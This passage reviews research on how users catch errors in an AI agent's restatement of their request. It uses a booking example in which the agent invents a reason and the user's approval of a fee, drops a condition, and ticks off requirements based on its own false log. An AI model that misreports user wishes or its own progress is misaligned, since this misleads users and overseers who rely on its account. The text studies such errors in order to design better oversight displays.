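4. It has to seat exactly twelve.
5. The Harbour Room charges a cancellation fee.
6. You have agreed to pay it.
7. You set no conditions on the cancellation.

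This version is just as wrong as the original, but the user can now reject each mistake separately. The second line takes for granted only that the user has some reason for cancelling, which is true, and makes the invented reason its main point. The fifth line states that there is a fee before the sixth mentions paying it. The fourth and seventh lines replace omissions with statements that the user can see are false.

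An agent usually doesn't detect the premises it invents, so a rule such as "emphasise whatever you invented" would fail when the user most needed it. The agent should instead emphasise every reason, requirement, number, condition and approval, even when it seems certain. Having to choose between "exactly" and "about" might also prompt the agent to reread the request and find the missing word.

Experiments support some of these wording rules better than others.

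| Rule | Support |
|---|---|
| Put the detail to check in focus | Experiments on the Moses illusion, and less directly on changed words |
| Put it in a main clause | Baker and Wagner's experiment with false information in paragraphs |
| Underline or italicise only the details to check | Experiments, though emphasis may also cause false alarms |
| Ask the user to check for accuracy | One experiment with misleading questions, and the Ann Arbor ballots |
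| Give each detail its own sentence | Inference, since Baker and Wagner tested clauses, not separate sentences |
| Say that a fee exists before calling it "the fee" | Inference from Loftus's studies of memory |
| State when there are no conditions | Inference, with some support from voters who noticed blanks more often than switched votes |
| Write "exactly" or "about" before a number | Inference from memory for meaning |
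| Get the restatement confirmed before asking anything else | Inference from the Moses illusion |

Nobody has tested the whole list together. Focus works partly by contrast, so seven emphatic sentences in a row may have less effect than one.

The rewritten version is also longer, at 58 words instead of 27, and would take about 15 seconds to read instead of seven. In the earlier made-up example, 60% of users read the restatement and half of those noticed the false approval, for a detection rate of 30%. If only 45% read the longer version, more than two-thirds of them would have to notice the approval to exceed that rate. An agent can reserve the longer version for requests where a mistake would be serious or hard to undo. For other requests, it can keep the restatement to one short sentence and leave out reasons the user never gave.

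## Showing the original request and the agent's assumptions

An interface can show the original request beside the restatement so that the user can compare the two without relying on memory.

### Ballots checked against a list

People who compare a copy with the original can catch almost every change. *Can Voters Detect Errors on Their Printed Ballots?* (Kortum, Byrne and colleagues, 2022) had 64 people in Houston vote on a touchscreen from a list of candidates, then check a printout that differed from the list in at least one contest. Across 1,440 contests, they missed three changes and raised one false alarm. If the groups, which saw different numbers of changes, were equal in size, the printouts contained 224 changes and people caught about 99% of them.

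Several conditions helped participants find differences. The researchers told them before they voted that this was their job, and afterwards told them to circle any differences they found. Participants kept the list throughout. The candidates had famous names, such as Indiana Jones and Thomas Edison, and each took up one line. Nobody hurried participants, who took an average of 57 seconds over 5 contests and 226 seconds over 40.

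In the group's 2020 study, people also had a list, but checking was optional, and only 76% of those who chose to check found a change. The written lists in Ann Arbor helped too, especially when a poll worker asked voters whether they had checked each selection. Having something to compare with seems to work best when people also know they have to check it line by line.

A confirmation step can show the user's request and the agent's version side by side, with a row for each detail, such as the date, the number of guests and the highest acceptable fee. The request column should contain only text the user typed, because if the agent paraphrases the request, it can put the same misreading in both columns.

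### Why sentences are harder to compare than names

Checking a restatement requires comparing its meaning with that of the original request, rather than matching names. *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* (2026), which proposes a way to check AI-produced research, lists what a faithful version of a claim has to keep, including the same objects, conditions and presuppositions, and every quantitative detail. Someone comparing two sentences about a restaurant has to do much of this checking in their head.

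Some comparisons can't be settled until a person chooses between two readings. In the paper's example, "the largest value is 0.37" could mean an exact value or a rounded one. Similarly, "for twelve" could mean exactly twelve or about twelve.

Even experts who have the original in front of them can disagree about whether a restatement keeps its intent. *TerminalWorld* (2026) used AI to turn recordings of command-line work into written tasks. Three of its authors then judged whether 150 of these tasks kept the intent of the person in the recording. By majority vote, 9% did not. Each pair of judges disagreed on 5–7% of the tasks, which is a lot compared with that 9%.

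### Three studies of how agents explain their work

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how well people find errors in an agent's work. The agent was Magentic-UI, a Microsoft research system that operates a web browser for its user. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company.

In the first study, people ran three tasks at once using the normal display, a long log of steps with summaries and screenshots. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. For six people, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Three of those people noticed the estimate, but none of the three reached the right answer.

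The agent also assumed that the family lived outside Washington State, which affected the price. Only two people noticed, one because the agent prompted them and the other because they happened to be watching. For a children's museum that listed all its prices on one page, the agent assumed that the family lived in the state. The aquarium's site required visitors to tick a box to claim residency, so the agent's assumption may have depended more on the website than on the user.

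The second study compared three ways to summarise an agent's finished work. A flowchart showed the agent's actions in order. A citation display gave a short written answer with links to screenshots. A specification listed the task's requirements, with a tick beside each one the agent had met, followed by the assumptions the agent had made. People judged whether each answer was correct, and could also say that they had too little information.

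| Display | Accuracy on wrong answers | Accuracy on right answers | Average time on wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 7.1 minutes |
| Citation | 52% | 83% | 4.9 minutes |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 9.0 minutes |

The specification may look best because its errors were easier to find, since each display had its own three tasks. The gap between 39% and 65% is also only six judgements out of 23. The participants' explanations are more informative. Many who accepted a wrong answer said the agent's process looked reasonable, and one wrote that the steps "seem logical, so I would believe it is correct".

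For the third study, the researchers added the requirements and assumptions to the full log and linked each one to the relevant text and screenshots. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with the plain log and four with the new display. Half of the answers were wrong. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages and averages.

| | Plain log | New display |
|---|---|---|
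| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Right answers accepted | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Average time to catch a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1–7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |
| Confidence when accepting a right answer (1–7) | 5.0 | 4.7 |

Overall accuracy rose from 73% to 77%, but only because people rejected fewer right answers. They caught wrong answers about 40 seconds faster without catching any more of them.

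The change in confidence is more worrying. With the plain log, people who accepted a wrong answer were less sure than people who accepted a right one, so their doubts gave some indication of an error. With the new display, they were about equally sure either way. This finding is based on only 11 missed errors per display, and the confidence interval for the increase starts barely above zero. The speed gain is less certain, since its interval includes zero. Participants could also redo the task in a browser, which may have made the difference between the displays smaller than it would be in everyday use.

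### A list of requirements is also a restatement

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest that the green ticks may have made people overconfident. The researchers wrote the lists by hand but based them on the agent's own account, so if the agent wrongly reported in its log that it had met a requirement, the display showed a tick.

A real product would have the same weakness. In the Harbour Room example, the agent would list "cheaper than the Harbour Room" as a requirement, find a cheaper room and tick it off. The user would see a list of met requirements, including one they never asked for. A designer who surveyed users might find that they liked the list and felt sure of their decisions, but this wouldn't show that the list helped them notice invented requirements.

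Listing assumptions is still worthwhile. Participants praised the assumptions and sometimes used them to find errors, and some liked seeing what the agent had failed to find. But an agent can only list assumptions it has identified as assumptions. If it treats the user's approval of the fee as a fact, the approval won't be on the list, and a short list may look reassuring. Two participants reacted better, suspecting that a display with few or no assumptions had left something out.

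The ticks are easier to fix. An interface can reserve them for requirements that something other than the agent has checked. It can also show the user's own words beside each requirement, and leave the space empty if there are none.

### Links from each claim to its source

*Traceable Text* (Kambhamettu, Flores and Head, 2024) tested links of this kind on medical notes. Twenty people, most recruited from a patient and family advisory council, answered questions about notes with AI summaries. In the first part, the summaries contained real GPT-4 errors that either contradicted the note or went beyond it. For half of the questions, people could point at a phrase in the summary and see the matching passage highlighted in the note beside it.

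With the links, correct answers rose from 12.5% to 70%, and the average time fell from 2.9 to 1.8 minutes. People without links also had the source text, so making it available did little good by itself. Confidence didn't clearly change, which means that here too it was a poor guide to the display's value.

The questions probably made the links look more useful than they would be in a confirmation step, because each question directed people to a topic on which the summary and the note disagreed. A user reading a restatement gets no such hint and has to decide which phrases to check.

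Links can also be wrong. Clinicians reviewed 159 links and found 129 completely correct, 18 slightly off in meaning and 12 incorrect. A claim with no basis may have no link, or it may link to the closest passage. For example, the claim "You have approved the cancellation fee" might link to the user's phrase "if it's free to cancel". A user who followed the link would see the contradiction, but one who only noticed the link might take it as support.

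When a restatement drops a condition, it has no phrase that can be linked back to that condition. Kambhamettu and colleagues included a feature that could help. Holding down a key highlighted every passage of the note that the summary covered, so anything left out stayed unmarked. In the Harbour Room request, "if it's free to cancel" would be unmarked. The feature would probably highlight all of "about twelve", because "twelve" matches most of it, and so wouldn't show that "about" was dropped. The study tested only contradictions and unsupported additions, so it doesn't show whether people would use the feature to find omissions.

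### Marked differences, quotations and doubts

Software that compares two texts word by word can mark deletions as clearly as additions. This works badly when the agent writes a fresh sentence, since "find a less noisy venue" would count as a complete change from "find somewhere quieter". It would work much better if the agent edited the user's request instead of rewriting it:

> Cancel Thursday's booking at the Harbour Room ~~if it's free to cancel~~ **because it is too expensive**, and find somewhere **cheaper and** quieter for ~~about~~ twelve. **You have approved the cancellation fee.**

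All five changes are now visible, including the lost "about". Some of the prose is clumsy, and the method needs a single message to edit. After an hour of conversation there may not be one, but the interface can still mark what has changed since the last version the user approved. Three participants in the first study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues asked for something similar when the agent revised its plan, though the researchers didn't test it.

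An agent can also label each part of a restatement as quoted from the user or inferred. Ordinary software can check the quotations by searching the user's messages. If the agent labeled the approval as quoted, it would have to invent the words, and the search wouldn't find them. To keep "because it is too expensive", it would have to label the reason as inferred, which would encourage the user to question it. These labels take up little space, but they don't reveal a missing condition, and an accurate quotation can still mislead if it leaves out the rest of what the user wrote, as quoting only "twelve" would.

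Highlighting the parts an agent is unsure of works only if the agent doubts the right parts, and in MirageBench, models did not audit their own claims reliably. The model's probabilities may not solve this either. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues cite a study of highlighting in AI code suggestions titled *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough*. Highlights that miss an invented premise may also draw attention away from it, as emphasis on the wrong word did in the Moses experiments.

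### Describing the action instead of the request

Some interfaces translate the command the agent is about to run back into plain language. Most experience with this comes from database tools. A user asks a question, a model turns it into a query in SQL, the standard database language, and the interface explains what the query will do. The explanation can expose a wrong query even if the model understood the question.

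The evidence is mildly favourable for people who can't read SQL. In *Semantic Decomposition of Question and SQL for Text-to-SQL Parsing* (2023), people judged whether a query matched a question, and they seemed to find this easier when the query was in a more readable language than SQL (p < 0.06). The system in *Interactive Text-to-SQL Generation via Editable Step-by-Step Explanations* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) let users correct a query by editing its explanation, and it did better than several earlier systems in tests that included a study with 24 people.

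Experts gain less from explanations than non-experts do. In *Insights into Natural Language Database Query Errors* (2024), non-experts used explanations more, while one expert called running a query step by step "very redundant and time-consuming". *Natural Language Interfaces for Databases* (2025) cites a finding that interactive repair tools were neither more accurate nor faster than editing the SQL by hand. *SQLucid* (2024), which shows the user's question alongside a step-by-step explanation, concludes from earlier studies that explanations need to be concise because people get lost in complex queries.

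In the Harbour Room example, a description of the action might read, "Cancel Thursday's booking, pay a £40 fee, and book a table for 12." The fee and its size are now hard to overlook. The description omits the invented reason because the booking system never receives it, even though that reason may have determined which rooms the agent considered.

In *From Review to Reuse*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested diagrams of what an agent had done. Twenty regular users of agents reviewed finished tasks that contained an error, some with only a chat window and the results, and some with a diagram whose steps they could open. They judged the outcome correctly in 15 of 23 sessions with the diagram and 7 of 23 without it.

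These results look better than those Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues found for the flowchart, but they compared it with two other summaries, while Wu and colleagues compared their diagram with a chat window that showed little of the process.

The kind of error also made a big difference. In one task, the instructions to the agent swapped two groups of news articles, so each went to the wrong place. Five of six people caught this with the diagram, but only one of six did without it. In another task, the instructions left out a third spreadsheet page. One participant saw two branches in the diagram and said, "There should be a third branch." The omission was visible because the diagram had an obvious place for the missing part.

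Another omission was much harder to notice. The prompt told the agent to add only new customer reviews to a spreadsheet, but it added every review. Nobody caught this with the chat window, and only two of six people did with the diagram. Of the errors tested, this is the most similar to dropping the condition "if it's free to cancel" from a request.

People did best when they compared sources, for example by checking the output against the prompt. They were right in 17 of the 23 sessions where they compared, but in only 1 of the 10 where they looked at the output alone and 4 of the 8 where they looked at both output and diagram without comparing them. Careful people may be more likely to compare, so comparing may not explain the whole difference.

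### Letting software make the comparison

Software can also compare the restatement with the request before the user sees it. A second AI model can do this if it gets the user's own words, but models have been much better at finding additions than omissions.

*AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) gave 14 models a document and a copy with some lines removed, and asked which lines were missing. The best model averaged 71% on a score that penalizes both misses and false reports. When the researchers inserted lines instead, three models scored at least 86%. They did much better on omissions when a marker showed where each gap was, which suggests that unmarked gaps gave them nothing to focus on. Those models are now old. Ordinary software can find deleted lines perfectly, but restatements are harder to check because their wording changes.

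*Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) found a similar imbalance in models that reviewed answer keys. They caught 71–86% of planted additions, but the two smaller models caught only 10–15% of planted omissions. The largest model caught 37.5% of omissions but suggested more than five needless additions for every correct key.

In the most detailed test, which used newer models, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026, *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*) made pairs of medical consultation notes that differed by one error and tried eight ways of asking a model to score them. The model scored the faulty note lower 79–94% of the time when the error was an addition or alteration, but only 50–63% of the time when it was an omission, where guessing would give 50%.

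Rewording the instructions hardly helped. The researchers got better results by having the model first list the facts in the transcript, then check whether each one appeared in the note.

| Method | Notes with an omission that it flagged | Complete notes that it flagged |
|---|---|---|
| One overall score (best of the scored designs) | 8.3% | 6.5% |
| List the facts, then check each in separate steps | 24.6% | 2.7% |
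| The same procedure in a single prompt | 36.9% | 6.2% |

*Beyond Facts* (2025), an earlier study, supports the same conclusion. It split requests into separate constraints and scored responses on each, and its scores were closer to human grades than those of a simpler AI judge.

For the Harbour Room, the checker would list the user's conditions without seeing the restatement. It would then find that the restatement omitted "only if free" and changed "about twelve". Next, it would check each claim in the restatement against the request and find no support for the reason, the cheaper room or the approval.

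The error rates would probably be lower than those in the table, because a short request contains far fewer facts than a consultation. The overall-score designs also gave the model no room to reason, and a model from another family did better with one of the same prompts. Automatic comparison still seems most useful for invented premises, where the user has nothing in the request to compare them with. Fox and colleagues cite a study in which physicians caught about a quarter to a third of planted errors in AI-drafted messages, whether or not the errors were omissions.

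A team should test its checker against human judgements. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026) compared one AI judge of paraphrases with another. Only 1–2% of the paraphrases the first judge accepted failed the second's check. Measured against the second judge, the first's false rejection rate was 8–9% on one set of texts and 36–52% on another. This comparison can't show which judge was right. *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* warns that agreement between AI systems isn't evidence that a version is faithful.

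*OmitEHR* (Lin, Welch and colleagues, 2026) reports that its omission detector for hospital summaries takes 18 to 20 seconds and costs $0.03 to $0.13 per summary. Requests are much shorter than hospital records, so checking them should be quicker and cheaper, but even a few seconds is noticeable in a conversation.

False alarms may be a bigger problem. Suppose that 3% of restatements drop something important, and a checker performs as in the last row of the table. Out of 1,000 restatements, it would flag 11 of the 30 faulty ones and 60 of the 970 complete ones, so only about one flag in six would be right. Users who saw every flag would soon learn to ignore them. When a restatement is flagged, the agent could instead reread the request and rewrite the restatement, then show the user the phrase in question only if the checker flags the new version too.

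## Asking questions and making corrections easy

An agent that shows a restatement has already decided what the user wants, and the user has to find any mistakes. An agent can instead ask about a detail before deciding it. In the Harbour Room example, it could ask, "Do you still want to cancel if there is a fee?" The user then only has to answer the question, rather than spot a false approval in a paragraph of text.

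### Design questions instead of a plan

*Decision-Oriented Programming with Aporia* (Kasibatla, Pierce and colleagues, 2026) compared these two approaches. Aporia is an experimental coding assistant. The programmer types a goal, such as limiting who can see the details of a conference submission, and Aporia responds with yes/no questions like "Should reviewer identities be hidden from authors?" Each question comes with an argument for either answer and links to the relevant code. The programmer can add a comment, ignore the question, or enter a decision that Aporia didn't ask about. The answers go into an editable list. Aporia also writes tests for each decision and runs them on the finished code.

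Eight students and six professional engineers each spent 25 minutes on one task with Aporia and 25 minutes on another with Claude Code, which mostly wrote plans for approval and occasionally asked questions. Both tools used the same model. Afterwards, participants described the rules their program followed, without looking at the program or its code. The researchers split each description into single policies, such as whether reviewers can see authors' names, and checked each policy against the code.

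| | Aporia | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Policies described per person | 10.9 | 10.4 |
| Described policies that the code contradicted | 4.7% | 12.1% |
| Policies in the code that the person didn't mention | 1.7 | 2.6 |

The difference in the last row could be due to chance. Participants also made about three times as many decisions with Aporia, though the researchers had to judge what counted as one decision in a Claude Code chat. Nine participants said Aporia raised points they hadn't considered. One participant who had approved a plan from Claude Code began to doubt it only while filling in the survey, and said, "I was not careful enough to approve the plan."

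This is the most direct evidence that asking can work better than seeking approval, but the study is small. The averages imply roughly 7 contradicted policies with Aporia and 18 with Claude Code across all 14 people. The study measured how well people understood the result, not whether they could catch planted changes. Some contradictions were probably coding mistakes, as when one participant wrote that unrelated users could see nothing, but the code let them open the paper's PDF. Aporia's tests may have prevented some mistakes like this, and the study can't separate the effect of the tests from that of the questions.

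People didn't always think before answering questions. One participant admitted to "just kind of clicking yes" on some of them. Another would normally have answered no to a question about setting a limit, but changed their mind after seeing that the existing code already set one. That may have been sensible, but an agent could change someone's answer in the same way by showing misleading evidence beside a question.

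### How people correct a computer

When an agent does show its interpretation, a user who notices a mistake still has to correct it. The probability that they do, P(correct, given noticed), is the last factor in the correction rate. It can be well below 1, since some people in the choice-blindness experiments noticed a swap and said nothing.

Designers of telephone systems studied this problem decades ago because their software often misheard callers. An *explicit confirmation* only checks what the system understood, as in "So you want to travel to Amsterdam?" An *implicit confirmation* includes that understanding in the next question, as in "When do you want to travel to Amsterdam?" This saves time when the system is right, but when it is wrong, the caller has to reject something the question presupposes, which is harder than answering no.

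*Error Detection in Spoken Human-Machine Interaction* (Krahmer, Swerts and colleagues, 2001) analysed 443 confirmations and the callers' replies, taken from 120 calls that 20 people made to two Dutch train timetable systems. In 145 cases, the system had misheard the caller or made a wrong assumption, for example that the caller wanted to travel that day. Callers reacted to these assumptions, which are much like invented premises, in the same way as they did to misheard words.

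| Reply to a mistaken confirmation | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|
| Contained "no" or an equivalent | 56.6% | 15.4% |
| Gave corrected information | 72.6% | 92.3% |
| Average length | 3.4 words | 7.1 words |
| Caller said nothing | 2.6% | 10.3% |

Callers often corrected the system without saying "no", especially after an implicit confirmation. The figures for implicit confirmations are rough, because they come from only 29 mistakes. After explicit confirmations, 6.1% of replies to a mistake contained "yes" or an equivalent, perhaps because the caller was accepting the part that was right. Krahmer and colleagues give the example "Yes, but to Amsterdam Amstel", which names a different station in the same city.

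The study doesn't show how often callers accepted mistakes, because the researchers set aside 44 exchanges that included accepted errors, interruptions and unrelated questions. Even if all 44 were accepted errors, callers would have accepted only 23% of the mistakes, a much lower rate than in most of the choice-blindness experiments. But a wrong station is a large error, and callers heard it in a short sentence about the one thing they were trying to do.

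An agent should therefore look for corrections in every reply. If it says "a room for twelve" and the user replies "twelve or so, and only if it's free to cancel", the user has corrected two details without objecting to anything. Software can recognise many such replies. In 97% of exchanges, a program using features that researchers had labelled by hand correctly judged whether the system had made a mistake. Always guessing that it hadn't would have been correct in 68%.

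People seem to want different kinds of confirmation depending on whether an error has occurred. Sagawa, Mitamura and Nyberg (2004), in *A comparison of confirmation styles for error handling*, found that users preferred a single confirmation at the end when there were no errors, but explicit confirmation when an error occurred. Krahmer and colleagues similarly suggest starting with implicit confirmation and switching to explicit confirmation when the user shows signs of trouble.

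Nuance's *Requesting confirmation*, a guide for designers of voice applications, recommends explicit confirmation when the system's confidence is low or when it is about to do something it can't undo. It warns that with implicit confirmation, users may not notice an error, may be unsure how to correct it, or may be reluctant to. The rule about actions that can't be undone is more useful against invented premises than the rule about low confidence, since an agent may be completely confident in them.

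### When people confirm something false

Asking users to confirm explicitly gets an answer, but they may say yes by mistake. Survey researchers have studied this problem in surveys that interview the same people repeatedly. In *proactive dependent interviewing*, the interviewer reminds people of what they said last time before asking about their situation now. This helps them remember and reduces false changes in the data, but it also gives them an answer they can simply accept.

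Eggs and Jäckle's *Dependent Interviewing and Sub-Optimal Responding* examines a German panel survey in which an error gave some people false reminders of their earlier answers about welfare benefits. The researchers checked these people's replies against official records and found that a large proportion had confirmed the false information.

People with more complicated benefit histories were more likely to confirm it, and personality also seemed to matter. But Eggs and Jäckle found that neither cognitive ability nor motivation nor signs of taking shortcuts elsewhere in the survey predicted who would. The main problem seems to have been that the question was hard, not that some people were careless.

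An agent's users should do better, because they usually have to remember a much more recent statement. But the risk probably grows in a long conversation where the user changes their mind several times. Someone who began with ten guests, then considered fourteen and settled on "about twelve" may accept any of these numbers when the agent reads it back.

People may also say yes for reasons unrelated to memory. One is *acquiescence*, the tendency to choose answers such as "yes" or "strongly agree" regardless of the question. *Probing in Cognitive Interviews Can Promote Acquiescence* examines this in interviews that test draft survey questions. The concern is that people asked whether they had a particular problem with a survey question may say yes even if they didn't. They can't simply agree if the interviewer instead asks what they understood the survey question to mean.

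Suggestions can influence answers to other kinds of questions too. *Suggestive Interviewer Behaviour in Surveys* reports an experiment in which people gave an answer more often when the interviewer had suggested it. Interviewers also suggested a particular aspect of ageing when they asked people for the reasons behind an answer. People later rated the effect of one of the two suggested aspects as greater. If an agent asks "Is that because of the price?", a user who hadn't thought about the price may say yes, and may give price more weight from then on.

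One way to reduce the harm from a careless "yes" is to make it the safer answer. "Should I keep the booking unless it's free to cancel?" and "Should I cancel even if there's a fee?" concern the same decision, but a careless yes to the second could cost the user money. Another way is to replace "yes" and "no" with buttons that name the actions, such as "Keep the booking" and "Cancel and pay £40", which should make it harder to agree out of habit. Neither idea has been tested directly.

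### How often programmers correct their agents

Recorded sessions suggest that programmers, at least, are willing to object. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from open-source programmers who had agreed to share them. In the Claude Code sessions, users interrupted the agent or pushed back on 50.2% of prompts. The agent stopped to ask a question in only about 3% of turns.

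The 50.2% counts users' objections but not the mistakes they let through, so it isn't a correction rate. If a programmer misses an invented requirement, the log looks the same as if there had been nothing to correct. "Pushback" also covers reports of broken code and changes of mind, neither of which means the agent misunderstood the request. A language model assigned the labels, and in a check of 100 prompts, it agreed with the researchers 79% of the time on whether a prompt was pushback.

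The sample probably overrepresents engaged users, since everyone in it had installed a tool for recording their work. It also leaves out sessions where someone gave up and saved nothing. Still, based on these figures, users' reluctance to object looks like a smaller problem with coding agents than it was in some laboratory experiments.

Users often interrupted just as the agent finished a plan. The action that ends Claude Code's planning stage made up only 0.1% of all agent actions, but 14.7% of the last actions before an interruption. Baumann and colleagues take this to mean that users often redirect the agent before it changes any code. Some of these interruptions may be users declining the plan, if the logs record a declined plan as an interruption. In either case, users were objecting when a correction takes the least work.

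Correcting an agent can still be clumsy. In one session, a user asked for changes to a README file, which explains what a project does, but the agent began running installation commands. The user interrupted it and repeated the original request word for word. Clicking a "That's not what I asked for" button next to the agent's interpretation would have been quicker, but it wouldn't have told the agent what was wrong.

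### Pausing for the user's choice

A user can't correct a decision they don't know about. In *Morae*, Peng, Li and colleagues (2025) studied this problem among blind and low-vision people, who often can't see what alternatives a website offers. Four participants used a web agent for a week. When one asked for the cheapest sparkling water, the agent chose one of several products tied for the lowest price without mentioning the others. Interviews suggested that in 95% of such ambiguous cases, the participants didn't realise there had been a choice.

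Morae is an agent that pauses at these points. At each step, its language model generates and answers questions about whether several options fit the request or whether the user has left something out. If either is true, Morae collects the information the user needs to choose, then stops and shows a form with the options, including any values the website has already filled in.

Ten other blind and low-vision people compared Morae with OpenAI's Operator and with the agent from the first study.

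| | Morae | Operator | Earlier agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of choices that matched the user's preferences | 4.0 | 3.0 | 1.9 |
| Average time per task | 129 seconds | 87 seconds | 56 seconds |

All ten participants preferred Morae, even though it was the slowest agent. However, they knew they were in a study, and they used each agent only briefly.

Deciding when to pause was harder. In a separate test of 256 tasks, half of which needed a pause, Morae paused at the right point in about 66% of the tasks that needed one. About 40% of its pauses were unnecessary or too early. A simpler version, instructed to pause whenever the user's preferences were unclear, paused at the right point in only 18% of those tasks. Both versions used GPT-4o, now an old model, so current agents may do better.

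Whichever model it uses, Morae's method checks for missing information, and an invented premise makes it seem that nothing is missing. Questions therefore work best before the agent has filled a gap with an invented premise. After that, the user still needs a fixed rule, such as confirmation before every payment.

### Questions that take something for granted

A question can also contain an invented premise. Suppose the agent asks, "Should I put the cancellation fee on your personal card or your work card?" The question presupposes that there is a fee and that the user is willing to pay it. A user who picks either card appears to have accepted both premises and approved the payment, even if they were only thinking about which card to use.

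A yes/no question can have the same fault. If the agent asks "Is the high price your main reason for cancelling?", a user who just answers "no" denies that price is the *main* reason but doesn't challenge the claim that the price is high. The agent might then treat price as a secondary reason and still look for cheaper rooms.

Before asking a question, an agent can list what it takes for granted and check whether the user can reject each item with one of the available answers. For the question about cards, the check would fail twice. The agent could repair it like this:

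1. Look up the venue's terms to find out whether there is a fee.
2. If there is one, say so and ask for the decision: "The Harbour Room charges £40 to cancel. Should I keep the booking, or cancel and pay?"
3. Ask which card to use only if the user chooses to pay.

The user already said to cancel only if it's free, so an agent that kept this condition wouldn't need to ask. It could leave the booking alone and report the fee.

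Kasibatla and colleagues warn of a similar risk in programming, where an assistant might ask about a feature that doesn't exist in the code, though they didn't see this happen in their study. They suggest using program analysis to guarantee that whatever a question refers to exists. Software could do the same for a booking by allowing the agent to mention a fee only if one appears in the venue's terms. This would confirm that the fee exists, but not that the user is willing to pay it.

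### Choosing the form of the answer

The way a user can answer also affects which mistakes they are likely to catch.

| Form | Harbour Room example | Main advantage | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes/no | "Should I keep the booking if there is a fee?" | Very quick to answer | The user says yes without thinking |
| Multiple choice | "If there is a fee: keep the booking, cancel and pay, or ask me again" | Shows options the user may not know about | The right answer may not be on the list |
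| Editable field | "Guests: about 12" | The user can fix one detail without rewriting the request | The user leaves a wrong value in place |
| The user's own words | "What does the new room need?" | There is nothing to agree with | It is slower, and the user may forget something |

None of these studies compared all four forms as ways to catch invented premises, so choosing between them depends partly on judgement. Kasibatla and colleagues first had programmers write out an answer to every question, but found in early trials that yes/no questions with an optional comment took less effort. Five participants in the main study said the yes/no format made it easy to approve decisions they agreed with, but it also makes bad decisions just as easy to approve.

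The comment box lets users add some of what a yes/no question leaves out. In an example from the paper, an imagined programmer says yes to hiding reviewers' names from authors, then adds that authors' names should be hidden from reviewers too. With only yes and no buttons, the programmer could not have added the second requirement.

Multiple choice works well when the agent has found real alternatives, as with the sparkling water, but less well for asking about reasons. If an agent offers "too expensive", "too noisy" and "too far away" as reasons for leaving the Harbour Room, the user may pick one they would never have volunteered. The agent shouldn't ask for a reason if the search doesn't depend on it.

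Editable fields work well for numbers, dates and limits if the agent fills in only what the user said. A field that reads "Maximum price: less than the Harbour Room" is another altered restatement, and the user may overlook it. An empty field marked "optional" doesn't attribute anything to the user. Morae's forms also label default values, so users can see which values they didn't choose.

Having the user restate the whole request would give the agent an independent version to compare with its own. But it would be tiresome, and the user might leave out a condition because they had already mentioned it. Asking about one important detail, without showing the agent's answer, takes less effort. If the agent asks "How many guests are coming?" and the user says "twelve, maybe thirteen", software can compare this with the agent's "twelve" and find the difference.

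Survey researchers have a similar method called *reactive dependent interviewing*, in which the interviewer asks the question first, then uses the earlier answer only to check the new one. *The Effects of Dependent Interviewing on Responses to Questions on Income Sources* describes an experiment that compared this with reading out the earlier answer first and with not using it at all. If an agent asks first, the user can't simply accept a false version. But the user has to repeat a detail, so the method is worth using only when getting that detail wrong would cause serious problems.

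Repeating an item in one's own message may also help people remember the conversation with less bias. *Explicit feedback from users attenuates memory biases in human-system dialogue* compared people who accepted a computer's suggestions by repeating them word for word with people who accepted them implicitly. Repeating the suggestions reduced the biases in what people remembered of the conversation.

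### How many questions people will tolerate

Nobody has established how many questions an agent can ask before users stop answering them properly. The closest evidence comes from Aporia's early trials, where showing too many questions at once overwhelmed people and showing too few left them waiting, so the researchers settled on five at a time. Five suits programmers designing a new feature but would be far too many for someone cancelling a booking.

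Participants' ratings of mental demand, effort and frustration were not clearly different between Aporia and Claude Code. One participant said they would normally have stopped after five or six decisions, but carried on because Aporia's questions kept coming and seemed worth considering. Others complained that some questions were irrelevant, "too detailed" or "too obvious". Many said they would want such questions for critical tasks or when they were unsure what they wanted, but not for small edits or when they had a clear goal.

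The variety of an agent's questions may matter as well as their number. Komatani, Ono and colleagues (2022) found in *Lexical Acquisition during Dialogues through Implicit Confirmation* that repeating the same type of question annoyed users even when its content was correct. Annoyance differs from habituation, since an annoyed user may be paying full attention. An agent that ends every message with "Is that right?" risks causing both annoyance and habituation.

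Users also differ in how much they want an agent to ask. One of Morae's users was happy for the agent to work alone, but thought other blind users might want more frequent pauses and suggested a setting for this. Such a setting is reasonable for questions of taste, such as the flavour of the water. Letting it switch off questions about payments or deletions would be risky, because a user who chooses fewer interruptions may assume the agent won't invent their approval.

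Asking fewer questions doesn't always save the user time. In *Curiosity by Design* (Darji and Lutellier, 2025), computing students compared answers from a coding assistant that asked clarifying questions with answers from one that didn't. In about 80% of cases, they preferred the answers that followed questions. But the students were rating finished conversations, so the study doesn't show how they would have felt about being interrupted.

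A developer can estimate whether a question is worth asking. Tasks took about 43 seconds longer with Morae than with Operator. Suppose a pause adds 43 seconds and a wrong guess takes ten minutes to fix. Pausing then saves time on average if it prevents a wrong guess more than about 7% of the time. If the user can undo the mistake in 20 seconds, pausing never saves time, and the agent should state its assumption and carry on. If the mistake can't be undone, such as paying a non-refundable fee, even a small chance of a wrong guess can justify the question.

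## How an accepted restatement changes what users remember asking for

If the user in the Harbour Room example accepts the altered restatement, the agent might ask them an hour later to confirm a venue that is "cheaper and quieter, as you asked". This gives the user a second chance to catch the invented requirement. If users were as likely to correct it the second time as the first, a correction rate of 24% would rise to 1 − 0.76² = 42% over the two confirmations. But if only 10% of those who missed it the first time caught it the second time, the total would be 0.24 + 0.76 × 0.10 = 32%.

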